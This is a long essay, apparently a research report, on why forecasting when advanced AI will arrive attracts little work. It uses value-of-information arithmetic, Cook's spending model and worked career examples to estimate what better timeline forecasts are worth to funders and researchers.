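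Interest also doesn't make the answer come sooner or encourage traders to share their reasoning, since a trader with a good model makes more money by keeping it private. Some groups now score forecasters on questions that resolve within a year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the previous year's survey were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI revenue growth. These scores give forecasters some feedback, but they may not show who is right about when advanced AI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

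### Earlier predictions gave the subject a bad name

People have been getting AI dates wrong since 1950, when Alan Turing made a prediction for the year 2000. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Where a predictor had given a range, Armstrong used the midpoint. The predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts. They rejected the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

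The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which put Ray Kurzweil and at least four others in both groups. They agreed with her, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of the predictions by AGI researchers, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. So the groups did differ, though this doesn't show which was better at forecasting.

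The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures were bound to include few long horizons. But the disagreement remains, as do the habit of choosing a date about twenty years off and an argument that did not depend on the database. Psychologists have found that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it, and forecasting the arrival of AI is about as unique as a task can be. Armstrong and Sotala added that steady work is much easier to predict than new ideas, and gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could sensibly date.

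The bad record of AI forecasts gave rise to a joke that Alexander calls "Platt's Law", which holds that advanced AI is always about thirty years away. That is soon enough to interest an audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired by the time the forecast can be checked. A report that Karnofsky drew on dated the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973 and concluded that later accounts often exaggerate it, but even an exaggerated account can damage the field's reputation. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reviews five well-known cases, starting with the Dartmouth conference, to draw lessons from the record.

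Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers the jokes put off, so the evidence for this cause is indirect. The embarrassment is surely weaker now. By January 2025 the leaders of AI companies were openly predicting AGI within two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the embarrassment could return.

### Everyone can use a forecast without paying for it

A published forecast is what economists call a public good. One person can use it without leaving less for anyone else, and its maker can't easily charge everyone who uses it. A ministry, a foundation and a student might all rely on the same estimate, but each would rather someone else paid for it. A company that pays for its own forecast has good reason to keep it private. Some people also hesitate to publish because they fear that forecasting an early arrival will speed up a race to build AI.

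Governments pay for weather forecasts partly because the forecasts are a public good. Most funding for work on AI timelines has come from philanthropists. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for Grace's surveys, and AI Impacts wrote in October 2025 that it had been "easy to find funding for this kind of work". This suggests that money is not the whole problem. AI Impacts had still not published the results of the survey's 2024 round by then, so it may have lacked staff more than funders. Paying $50 each to a couple of thousand respondents is also easier than promising a researcher a ten-year career. The public-good problem is probably a better explanation for how few donors support the field than for how few people work in it.

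### Nobody agrees on what would count

A forecaster builds a reputation by being right, which is difficult if people can't agree on what happened. Alexander found it "hard and subjective" to say when AI had first reached even narrow milestones. Broad ones are harder. For example, a popular Metaculus question defines AGI by four conditions, one of which involves handling physical objects. 80,000 Hours argues that this definition is too strict, since a system could do most remote jobs while robotics lagged behind, but also too lenient, because none of the conditions requires a system to carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas.

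More staff could write better questions, appoint judges in advance and track several milestones at once. But people want timelines for different reasons, so they would still disagree about which milestone matters.

### AI companies hold the best evidence

Forecasters outside AI companies usually see a model only when its maker releases it. The people inside have already tested it, know what is in training and can see how much it speeds up their own research. 80,000 Hours says that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have recently been among the most accurate forecasters, though too optimistic. They also have a financial interest in sounding optimistic, so outsiders have to discount their forecasts without knowing by how much.

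Inside knowledge may matter less than it seems, though. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his timelines after joining OpenAI, but in a comment that Alexander quotes, he attributed this mostly to having "tried to build models and think through the question again". He could have done much of that from outside. But this is one person's account of his own thinking from several years ago, when AI did less of the companies' research. Companies were still holding back relevant evidence when forecasters published new estimates in November 2026.

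### What changed after 2022, and what more money would change

The growth in forecasting since 2022 probably owes more to AI itself than to any argument that the work was neglected. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved 13 years closer. On Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI went from 50 years away to five in about four years. A nearer date makes forecasting more rewarding. At 5% interest, nobody would pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 in 50 years, even if certain to win, because 50 cents invested now would grow to more than $5 by then. If the contract settles in five years, anyone who puts the chance of winning above 64% has a reason to buy. A nearer date also makes the subject easier to take seriously and gives more people a personal reason to want an answer.

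But Epoch AI started in April 2022, before ChatGPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute started the same year. Donors had begun funding a public good before most people wanted it. Interest then surged, which gave these groups an audience and more to measure. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months its standing panel, which now answers questions every month, had raised its expectations of AI's impact.

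More funding would help most with the lack of jobs. A funder can offer forecasters the long-term jobs that universities don't, or pay AI researchers to spend a month on a question they would otherwise answer in a minute. It can also pay people to define clearer milestones.

Money would help much less with the lack of feedback and with company secrecy. A funder can pay forecasters for their time instead of waiting to reward their accuracy, but nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until then, and short-range tests have not yet shown whether people who expect advanced AI early are more accurate than people who expect it late. Companies would have to agree, or be required by law, to disclose what their unreleased models can do. So a larger budget would probably buy more forecasts, with clearer definitions and better arguments, but the arrival date could stay almost as uncertain.

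## How to calculate what a better forecast is worth

A forecast can be worth paying for if it improves someone's decision, even if it leaves the arrival date almost as uncertain as before. If the person would have done the same thing anyway, even a highly accurate forecast is worth nothing to them. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this value in the 1960s, mainly for businesses deciding whether to pay for a test or survey before committing themselves. The same arithmetic works for AI timelines, but the numbers it requires are much harder to find.

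### Choosing before the news and after it

Doss-Gollin's (2026) university lecture *Value of Imperfect Information* gives a simple example. The chance of rain is 30%. Carrying an umbrella costs $5 in nuisance whatever the weather, and getting caught in the rain without one costs $50. Someone with no forecast should carry the umbrella every day, at a cost of $5, because leaving it at home costs $15 on average. Someone with a perfect forecast would carry it only on wet days, at an average cost of $1.50. A perfect forecast is therefore worth $3.50 a day, and nobody should pay more than that for any forecast.

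Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, gave the general definition. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after the news, minus the expected result of the best choice without it:

V = Σ P(z) × max E[u(a) | z] − max E[u(a)]

Here a is a plan, u(a) is its payoff and z is a possible piece of news. E[u(a) | z] is the plan's average payoff once z is known, "max" picks the plan with the highest average, and the sum runs over every possible piece of news. Both halves of the formula use the same plans, payoffs and probabilities, but in the left half the decision-maker picks a plan separately for each piece of news, while in the right half she picks one plan for all of them.

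V is never negative, because she can always ignore the news and keep her original plan. It is zero if the same plan would be best whatever the news was. V is an average, so a forecast worth having can still lead to a worse outcome on a particular occasion. Both results also assume a lone decision-maker who knows how far to trust the news. When there are several decision-makers, a published forecast could set off a race that leaves everyone worse off.

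To decide whether to commission a study, the decision-maker subtracts its cost from V. The cost and the payoffs have to be in the same unit, which can be money or, as Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest, patients cured or hours spent on research.

The choice of unit matters more when comparing different people's decisions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility, which Raiffa and Schlaifer used, from the buying price, which is the most that someone should pay for the information. The two are the same for a risk-neutral person who measures everything in dollars, but they can otherwise differ, and the paper advises against using expected utility when attitudes to risk are important. So if a student and a foundation both say that a timeline forecast would be worth "two units" to them, it might not help them equally.

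### A crash programme or slow training

Suppose a foundation director has to choose between two plans. A crash programme would fund work on making AI systems like today's safe. Slow training would fund doctorates, which would produce better researchers, but only after several years. The director thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI comes early and a 60% chance that it comes late, and scores the results in points. All the numbers are invented.

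| Plan | AI comes early (40%) | AI comes late (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 5 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Slow training | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| The better plan in each case | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |

Without any news, the director should choose slow training, which averages 4.0, over the crash programme, which averages 3.8. With perfect information, she would know before deciding whether AI was coming early or late. She would run the crash programme if it was early and choose slow training if it was late. That would average 5.6, so perfect information is worth 5.6 minus 4.0, or 1.6.

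Raiffa and Schlaifer give a quicker way to reach the same number. They define opportunity loss as the gap between what a plan earns and what the best plan for the actual outcome would have earned. Slow training loses 4 points if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The expected loss of the best available plan always equals the value of perfect information. This method helps because people often find losses easier to estimate than total payoffs. A foundation may not know how much good either plan would do overall, but still have some sense of how much it would regret having trained students if AI arrived in four years.

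The value of perfect information also depends on how sure the director already is. If she is nearly certain, she doesn't expect to learn anything that would change her mind. The plans are equally good when the chance of early AI is 3/7, or about 43%, and perfect information is then worth 1.7, the most it can be worth with these payoffs. It would be worth only 0.4 if she thought the chance was 10%, and 0.3 if she thought it was 90%.

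### When the forecast may be wrong

No forecaster can offer perfect information about AI. Suppose instead that the director can hire one who is right 70% of the time, whether AI is coming early or late. She will get an "early" forecast 46% of the time. In 28% of cases AI is coming early and the forecaster is right (0.4 × 0.7), and in 18% it is coming late and the forecaster is wrong (0.6 × 0.3).

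After an "early" forecast, the chance of early AI is 28/46, or about 61%. The crash programme is now the better plan, with an average of 4.22 against 2.96 for training. After a "late" forecast, the chance of early AI is 12/54, or about 22%, and training is better, with an average of 4.89. Weighting the two results by how often they happen gives

0.46 × 4.22 + 0.54 × 4.89 = 4.58

so the forecast is worth 0.58, a little over a third as much as perfect information. If it costs more than that, the director should train students and save her money.

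If q is the forecaster's accuracy, a director who follows the forecasts will average 2.2 + 3.4q. This is higher than 4.0 only if q is above about 53%. Below that, the forecast is worth nothing to her, unless the forecaster is wrong more than 53% of the time and she knows it, in which case she could gain by doing the opposite. At 51% accuracy, the forecaster knows something about when AI will arrive, but too little to justify changing the plan. Above 53%, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.034, so an 80% accurate forecast is worth 0.92 and a 90% accurate one is worth 1.26.

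The director also has to know q. If she trusts a forecaster who is only guessing, and switches to the crash programme after every "early" forecast, she will average 3.9, which is worse than having no forecaster. This is one practical reason to measure forecasters' accuracy, and their measured record on AI is mixed.

Suppose she starts out 90% sure that AI is coming early. The crash programme is the better plan for her, and a "late" forecast from the same 70% accurate forecaster would lower her probability by 11 percentage points to 79%, still far above the 43% at which she would switch. The forecast would be worth nothing because she would follow the same plan whatever it said. A single forecast should change her plan only if its accuracy is above about 92%.

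### A spread of years

Advanced AI could arrive in any of many years, not just "early" or "late". Raiffa and Schlaifer also cover this case, for plans whose payoffs rise or fall by a constant amount with each unit of the unknown quantity, here the arrival year. Two such plans do equally well at a break-even year. Learning the true arrival year is worth nothing if it falls on the side of the break-even year that the decision-maker had already planned for. If it falls on the other side, the gain is proportional to its distance from the break-even year.

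For example, suppose that two plans do equally well if AI arrives in 12 years, and that the slower plan gains one point relative to the faster one for each year later that AI arrives. A planner gives equal chances to 5, 10, 20 and 30 years. The average is about 16 years, so the slower plan is better on average. If AI will arrive in 5 years, knowing this would let her switch to the faster plan and gain 7 points. If it will arrive in 10 years, she would gain 2, and if it will arrive in 20 or 30, she would gain nothing because she would keep the slower plan. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.25 points on average.

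All of that value comes from the early dates. A study that established only whether a late arrival meant 20 years or 30 would remove a decade of uncertainty but be worth nothing to this planner, because the slower plan is better either way. For a planner whose break-even point is 25 years, that might be the only question that matters. So forecasters need to know which decisions people will use a timeline for before they can tell which part of it deserves more research.

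In practice, payoffs level off rather than changing by the same amount every year forever, because whether AI is 80 or 90 years away hardly affects a foundation's choices this year.

### Uncertainty and importance

Research on when advanced AI will arrive isn't necessarily valuable just because the date is very uncertain and very important. Ronald Howard explained the general reason in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, so news that you have lost all your money in the stock market carries as much information as news that you are having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely. Howard argued that a decision-maker can't use a theory that leaves out consequences to work out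 which uncertainties matter.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Without more information, the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who would reveal one of the unknown numbers for a fee.

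Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by only 1/96. Knowing the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, or 27 times as much, even though the rival bid is only twice as uncertain. This is because the company could then win any contract it wanted by bidding slightly less than that bid. Knowing its cost would let it avoid bidding on work that would lose money, but it still wouldn't know whether it would win.

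Knowing both the company's cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values. Similarly, a funder who knew both when advanced AI would arrive and how hard it would be to make safe might well plan much better than one who knew either fact alone. Difficulty may also matter much more than the date, as the rival bid matters more than the company's cost in Howard's example, in which case a funder should spend the research budget on difficulty. We can't tell which is the case from the great uncertainty about dates.

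Howard compared the clairvoyant to the ideal engine, which engineers use to calculate the most any real engine could achieve. The clairvoyant's fee is likewise the most any real study could be worth. In his example, the company shouldn't hire cost accountants unless they charge considerably less than 1/96. Raiffa and Schlaifer apply the same limit to studies already under way. Once the foundation director has her 70% accurate forecast, perfect information would be worth only another 1.02 points to her, so she should never spend more than that on improving it.

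These calculations also assume that someone has already listed the plans. A graduate student in operations research, commenting on the LessWrong article *Value of Information*, objected that choosing a career is more of a search problem, in which finding the options is probably harder than picking one. Raiffa and Schlaifer similarly wrote that the decision-maker first has to select the reasonable contenders by intuition, and that formal methods are useful only after that. In the foundation's case, someone might think of a hedged plan that does fairly well either way, and adding it to the table could make the forecast worth less. But thinking hard about when AI will arrive might also lead the director to a plan she hadn't considered, a benefit the formula leaves out.

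### The forecast has to come in time

A forecast is worth something only if it arrives while the choice is still open. If a plan takes L years to pay off and AI is T years away, the plan has to start within T − L years, and a forecast that takes longer than that to produce can't help anyone start it in time. For example, if the crash programme needs three years and AI is five years away, the director needs the forecast within two years.

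This condition is hardest to meet when AI is coming soon. A four-year research project on timelines will finish with 26 years left if AI is 30 years away, but with only one year left if AI is five years away. One year is too short for most of the preparations that an early date would call for. So slow research on timelines mainly helps if AI comes late, although mistakes are hardest to repair if it comes early.

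The foundation director could start training students while she waits for the forecast, then switch to the crash programme if she gets an "early" forecast in two years. But by then she will have lost some time and money. Suppose switching then earns one point less than starting the crash programme today, so it yields 4 if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late. The value of perfect information falls from 1.6 to 1.2. The value of the 70% accurate forecast falls much further, from 0.58 to 0.12, because the director will sometimes lose that point on a switch that turns out to be a mistake. If she loses two points by switching instead of one, the forecast is worth nothing, while perfect information is still worth 0.8.

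Delaying both plans until the forecast arrives may be no better, so a rough forecast today can be more useful than a good one later. If each year of delay loses 0.3 points, waiting two years loses 0.6, slightly more than the forecast is worth.

Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasting to guide people who must act despite the uncertainty, and to find improvements in forecasting that could reduce it over time. Those improvements will help only with choices that are still open when they arrive, so a funder who wants to improve decisions should ask when the decisions will be made before asking how accurate the forecast could be. Annual choices are good candidates for better forecasting because a forecast that is too late for this year's budget can still inform the next one.

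### Cook's model of a funder's spending

The foundation example has two plans and made-up payoffs. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) did a similar calculation for the more realistic choice of how fast to spend money on reducing the risks from AI. A funder who expects AI soon should spend quickly, because money left over when it arrives is useless. One who expects it later should invest more and spend the larger sum over a longer period.

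Tristan Cook measured success as the probability that the arrival of AGI goes well, discounted so that success counts for less the later it comes. If p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t and δ is the discount rate, then the highest possible score is

∫ p(t) e^(−δt) dt

which is the score a funder would get if success were certain whenever AGI came. It can't be more than 1.

He then compared two timeline models. The "short" model has a median of 2027, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2025 and a 75% chance by 2030. The "medium" model, based on Metaculus community forecasts, has a median of 2039, with a 25% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2060. He worked out the best spending schedule for each model, then asked how well a funder would do by following one model's schedule when the other model was right.

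Cook did this in two ways. In his main model, a single funder decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence, meaning the ability to get ideas for reducing risk put into practice. In the capacity model, a community decides each year whether to build up its capacity, for example by hiring and training people, or to "crunch", which means using up capacity on work that reduces risk directly. These are the results when the problem is of medium difficulty, which in the main model means a 10% chance that AGI would go well if it arrived in the first year:

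| Model | Correction | Score on the old schedule | Score on the new schedule | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | from medium to short timelines | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Main | from short to medium timelines | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | from medium to short timelines | 0.113 | 0.134 | 19% |
| Capacity | from short to medium timelines | 0.148 | 0.217 | 47% |

In both models, a funder gains more by correcting a mistaken belief in short timelines than in medium ones. The summary at the top of Cook's post reverses this, with a 40% gain for moving to short timelines and 20% for moving to medium. The figures in the body are the ones to use because they match his discussion, where he concludes that people who are highly confident in short timelines and wrong gain the most.

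The asymmetry probably arises because a funder who spends everything by 2030 has little left if AGI comes in 2045, and has given up years of investment returns, while one who was too patient can still speed up after learning that time is short. Cook thinks the effect is larger in the capacity model partly because saving earns more in that model, so spending early gives up more.

### What Cook's figures are worth to an uncertain funder

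The percentages in the table are for a funder who goes from near certainty in one model to near certainty in the other. They don't show what a funder who is still unsure should pay for research, because she doesn't know which correction she will get, if any. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method averages over those possibilities.

Cook's figures give an upper limit on what a better forecast is worth. Suppose that a funder thinks the two timeline models are equally likely and follows the medium schedule. There is a 50% chance that this schedule is wrong and lowers her score by 0.035, so her expected loss is 0.0175. Learning which model is right can't be worth more than that, and would be worth less if she could find a compromise schedule that did better. Since she expects a score of 0.175 without this knowledge, the most she could gain is 10%. In the capacity model the limit is about 6%.

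That gain is much smaller than 35% or 47%, but it would improve the whole field's chance of success, because Cook imagined one funder paying for all the work on AI risk. Only about 1% to 4% of the field's staff seem to work on timing. A gain of even a few per cent would probably justify that much effort, if Cook's numbers were right and forecasters could achieve it. Learning the actual year would be worth more than learning which model to believe, since each model covers a wide spread of years.

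Cook also found that a funder gains almost nothing by adjusting the spending schedule when their confidence in short timelines changes by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it moves from 40% to 60%. Small changes in probability typically matter little when the choice is one of degree, such as how fast to spend, because a rate close to the best one does almost as well. They can matter more when the choice is between two separate plans. If the foundation director's probability of early AI rose from 40% to 50%, switching to the crash programme would gain her half a point, or 14%.

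So a funder has little reason to pay for research into whether a median should be 2030 or 2031. But several small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one, so it would be a mistake to ignore them all. The AI Futures Project now intends to update its forecasts regularly, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A funder could reasonably skip most of those updates, as long as she occasionally checks how far the forecast has moved since she last set her budget.

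Cook finds that very confident people have the most to gain from better timelines if they are wrong, but they expect to gain little because they think they are right. In the foundation example, a director who is 90% sure that AI is coming early values perfect information at only 0.3 points, though it would gain her 3 if AI is in fact coming late. The people who would benefit most from timelines research may therefore be the least willing to fund it. Cook also says that the returns are higher for people whose views on timing are not very settled, since new arguments are more likely to change their minds.

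In 2022, Cook believed that the community was spending much less than it would under even the medium schedule, so he didn't conclude from his results that everyone should slow down. If he was right, spending more was a good idea whichever timeline was correct, and knowing the date wouldn't have changed the direction of the advice. He also noted that much of the work people do in a rush builds skills that will be useful later, which reduces the harm of wrongly expecting short timelines.

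An appendix models the time that timelines research takes. Someone who spends a year studying when AI will arrive loses a year of other work, and benefits overall only if the research improves her later work enough to make up for it. This is more likely if she learns that AI will arrive later than she thought, because she then has more years to benefit. Cook called this model highly flawed and told readers to take it with "a massive grain of salt".

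The main results are uncertain too. Cook says that they rest on his own guesses about factors such as how quickly returns to spending diminish and how likely AGI is to go well, and he was less confident in them than in his earlier results on how fast to spend. The forecasts he used are also out of date. The short model gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2025, which has passed, and Metaculus forecasters have moved to much earlier dates since he took their 2039 median. The general pattern, in which large errors do a lot of harm and small ones do little, should hold when the dates are updated. The exact percentages probably won't, so they are a poor basis for setting a budget today.

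### Scoring questions by value of information

Researchers can also use these ideas to decide which questions to forecast. Forecasting platforms mostly let their users choose, and the popular questions aren't necessarily the informative ones. To find more informative questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study. They asked each which events in the coming decades would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

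Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was, and what they would think the chance of extinction was if it happened and if it didn't. The team used these answers to calculate what they called the question's value of information:

score = P(c) × D(c) + P(not c) × D(not c)

Here c is the event, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It captures how far the forecaster's probability of extinction would move on learning the answer. The team divided each question's score by the score of a question that would completely settle whether extinction will happen, to get a percentage of the maximum. For example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise it to 5%. A question about that event would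 score about 9%.

None of the real questions scored that high on average. The best question was about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectually, and it scored 6.34%. The second best, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take away basic rights or freedoms from a sizeable part of a country's population by 2030, for instance by freezing people's assets or keeping them from voting. For comparison, the best of 10 of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

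Questions about AI capabilities, which are the closest to timelines, scored poorly. A question on when machines would match human intelligence scored only 0.14%, while one on revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, scored 1.68%. Someone could take this as evidence that timing doesn't matter much, since learning when human-level AI arrives would barely change these forecasters' minds about extinction.

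That reading has two problems. First, the evidence is thin, because only eight people rated the questions, they spent no more than a minute on each, and as a group they were fairly sceptical about the danger from AI. Second, experts in the same study who were more worried about that danger tended to prefer questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had managed to make AI do what people intend.

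More importantly, the score measures how much a forecaster's beliefs would change, while Raiffa and Schlaifer's V measures how much a decision would improve. The two can differ widely. In the foundation example, the 70% accurate forecast removes only about 12% of the director's uncertainty by the measure McCaslin's team used, but it is worth 36% as much as perfect information.

They can even put questions in the opposite order. Suppose that the director, who starts with a 40% chance of early AI, can learn the answer to one of two questions:

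| Question | Possible results | Share of uncertainty removed | Worth to the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has progress stalled? | 10% chance that early AI falls to 17.5%; otherwise it rises to 42.5% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Has progress sped up? | 50% chance that early AI rises to 45%; otherwise it falls to 35% | 0.8% | 0.075 |

The question about a stall would reduce her uncertainty more, but no answer to it would move her estimate past the 43% at which she would switch plans. The question about faster progress would reduce her uncertainty less than half as much, but it is the only one worth paying for. *CruxBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models can write informative questions about the future, also warns that measures of reduced uncertainty and measures of better decisions can rank the same questions differently.

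A question can also score highly without helping anyone decide what to do. The experts' forecasts implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems took away people's rights or freedoms on a large scale than if they didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that such an event might frighten leaders into taking the risk seriously, making extinction less likely. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event, and that worried participants in another study had expected the danger to fall after a series of warnings that involved deaths or great damage. A large change in the estimated risk earns a high score whether the risk rises or falls, but a government would respond very differently in each case.

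A researcher could score timing questions by what they are worth to a planner. This would require conditional forecasts like those McCaslin's team collected, but about the arrival of advanced AI instead of extinction, and a table of payoffs like the foundation director's. Forecasters can supply the probabilities, but the payoffs have to come from the people who will make the decisions.

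## Careers, research and policy choices that depend on timing

The better choice between a master's degree and a job may depend on when advanced AI arrives. Trevor Levin worked through that choice in June 2026 for Coefficient Giving's newsletter. He gives real dates and a full set of assumptions, so anyone can check how much the timing matters.

### A master's degree or a job

Levin imagines someone who wants to influence AI policy. She can take an entry-level job in January 2027, or study public policy until the end of 2028 and then start work. She would have no effect while studying, but the degree would make her 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her CV will matter more.

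Suppose she plans around a single date and expects transformative AI at the end of 2033. She would have seven years of work without the degree or five with it. Five years at 1.4 times the effect equal seven ordinary years, so the two options are tied.

Levin next weighted each four-year period, roughly a presidential term, by the chance that AI would arrive in it. The degree came out barely ahead. But this method still treats her work as worthless once AI arrives, which Levin thinks is wrong. People have probably already made some of the decisions that will shape AI's effects. They will make others shortly before or after someone builds an AI that could wipe out humanity, and if humanity survives, people will still have to decide how to use AI. So he asked what share of the important decisions would fall in each period.

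He took the shares from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt gave about a 50% chance that AI would be doing all AI research and development by March 2031, yet he placed 60% of the importance after 2032.

Finally, Levin adjusted for leverage, meaning how much difference the same work makes depending on when AI arrives. He assumed that work counts three times as much if the decisions come before 2029 and a third as much if they come after 2036.

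| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share adjusted for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The totals below are a reconstruction from these shares. They leave out the years after 2036, when the degree makes no difference.

| | Job now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
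| Important decisions only | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 |
| Adjusted for leverage | 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 | 1.4 × (24 + 19) = 60 |

The degree comes out slightly ahead on the first line and far behind on the second. Levin warns that his leverage figures are "quite possibly" totally wrong, because he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. But the job would still come out ahead with a figure well below 3, since the two options tie when early work counts 1.2 times as much as later work and the job is better at anything above that. The figure for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice.

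### How far a forecast could change the student's mind

Without the adjustment for leverage, the student should take the degree only if less than about 17% of the important decisions will come before 2029, assuming the later periods keep their relative sizes. A forecast that moved that share from 15% to 20% would change her best choice, but would gain her only about three points because the two options are so close. With the adjustment, the degree is better only if the share is below about 7%, so she could ignore most new forecasts.

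She could also go wrong by using a good forecast of the wrong thing. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (ryan_greenblatt, 2026), where SWE stands for software engineering, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from around 15% previously. If the student used 30% as her weight for the years before 2029, she would take the job by 67 points to 52, even without adjusting for leverage. If she used Greenblatt's 15% for the share of important decisions, she would take the degree. He gave both figures within about two months. She therefore needs a forecast of when people will make the important decisions, and the date of a technical milestone is only part of that.

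Suppose that all the important decisions will fall in one period and that Levin's shares are the chances of each. With a perfect forecast of that period, she would take the job if it was before 2029 and the degree if it was between 2029 and 2036. Her average score would be 78 instead of 63, a gain of 24%, or 20% with the adjustment for leverage. Both gains are upper limits, since the decisions will probably be spread over several periods.

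The assumption that a student has no effect may also be too harsh. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. She argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that people spend too much time on the subject, though she thinks career planning is one of the better reasons to consider it. People who come to her for advice often say that a doctorate is "ruled out", as if they could do nothing useful until they had finished it. Elmore organised a student group while doing her own doctorate at Harvard. If Levin's student could achieve 60% as much while studying as she would in the job, the degree would be worth as much as the job, even after the adjustment for leverage.

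Whether preparation is worth the delay also depends on how much it increases a person's influence. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours thinks that people can increase their influence roughly tenfold by building up skills, organisations or movements, and that this can easily make up for the chance of finishing too late. On Levin's adjusted figures, someone who had no effect until 2033 would have to be 4.5 times as effective from then until the end of 2036 to match a person who started work now. A master's degree that adds 40% would fall far short of that, but a tenfold gain would more than justify the wait. Todd's figure is rough, though, and few people can know in advance that they will achieve anything like it.

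Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from his master's degree and says he probably won't go back, but he doesn't advise everyone to skip graduate school.

### Whether to study today's AI systems

In an April 2025 reply to Elmore, Levin listed several choices that would be easier if people had a narrower range of dates. One of them concerns technical research. If the AI systems that transform the world arrive in 2028, they will probably resemble the ones we have now, and a safety researcher can test her methods on current models. If they arrive in 2045, they may work quite differently, and much of what she learned may not apply.

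Greenblatt thinks most people working on AI risk should focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives soon. One of his reasons is that few people are working on the problem now, while world leaders and many others would have time to get involved if AI came later. Work on the near future is also easier to target, because we probably already know which companies and countries will build the decisive systems and roughly what techniques they will use. He thinks an early arrival is more dangerous, and that most work to reduce risk does more good where the risk is high. People may also think better about a problem that is close and concrete.

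He adds that people who prepare for an early date lose less if they are wrong. He thinks research aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while research aimed at late AI tends to be less useful if it comes early. Levin similarly argues that a master's degree still helps if AI takes longer than expected, but someone doing research for the 2040s has to guess what AI will look like then, and could guess badly even if the date is right.

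If Greenblatt is right about this, better forecasts are worth less to technical researchers than they first appear. In the foundation director's terms, preparing for early AI would have a small opportunity loss at either date, so learning the date would gain little. But nobody seems to have measured how well research carries over from one kind of AI system to another, and Greenblatt is relying on his own judgement. His advice also depends partly on when he expects advanced AI to arrive. Someone who shares Ord's median of 2038 could accept Greenblatt's claims about leverage and still give later dates more attention than he does.

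### What success is worth at each date

People who argue for focusing on early AI arrival dates usually ask when they can reduce the risk most. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also takes into account how good the future would be if they succeeded. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the world would then go well than if it would fall to a dictator a year later.

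The research note compares three dates by which AI might be doing all AI research and development. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build the decisive systems, in a world much like the present one. Software improvements would probably compound quickly, leaving governments little time to respond. If it happens by 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but China or a government project might have moved ahead, and society will have had a decade to get used to AI. If it happens by 2045, China and the United States will be about equally likely to lead, and progress afterward will probably be slower.

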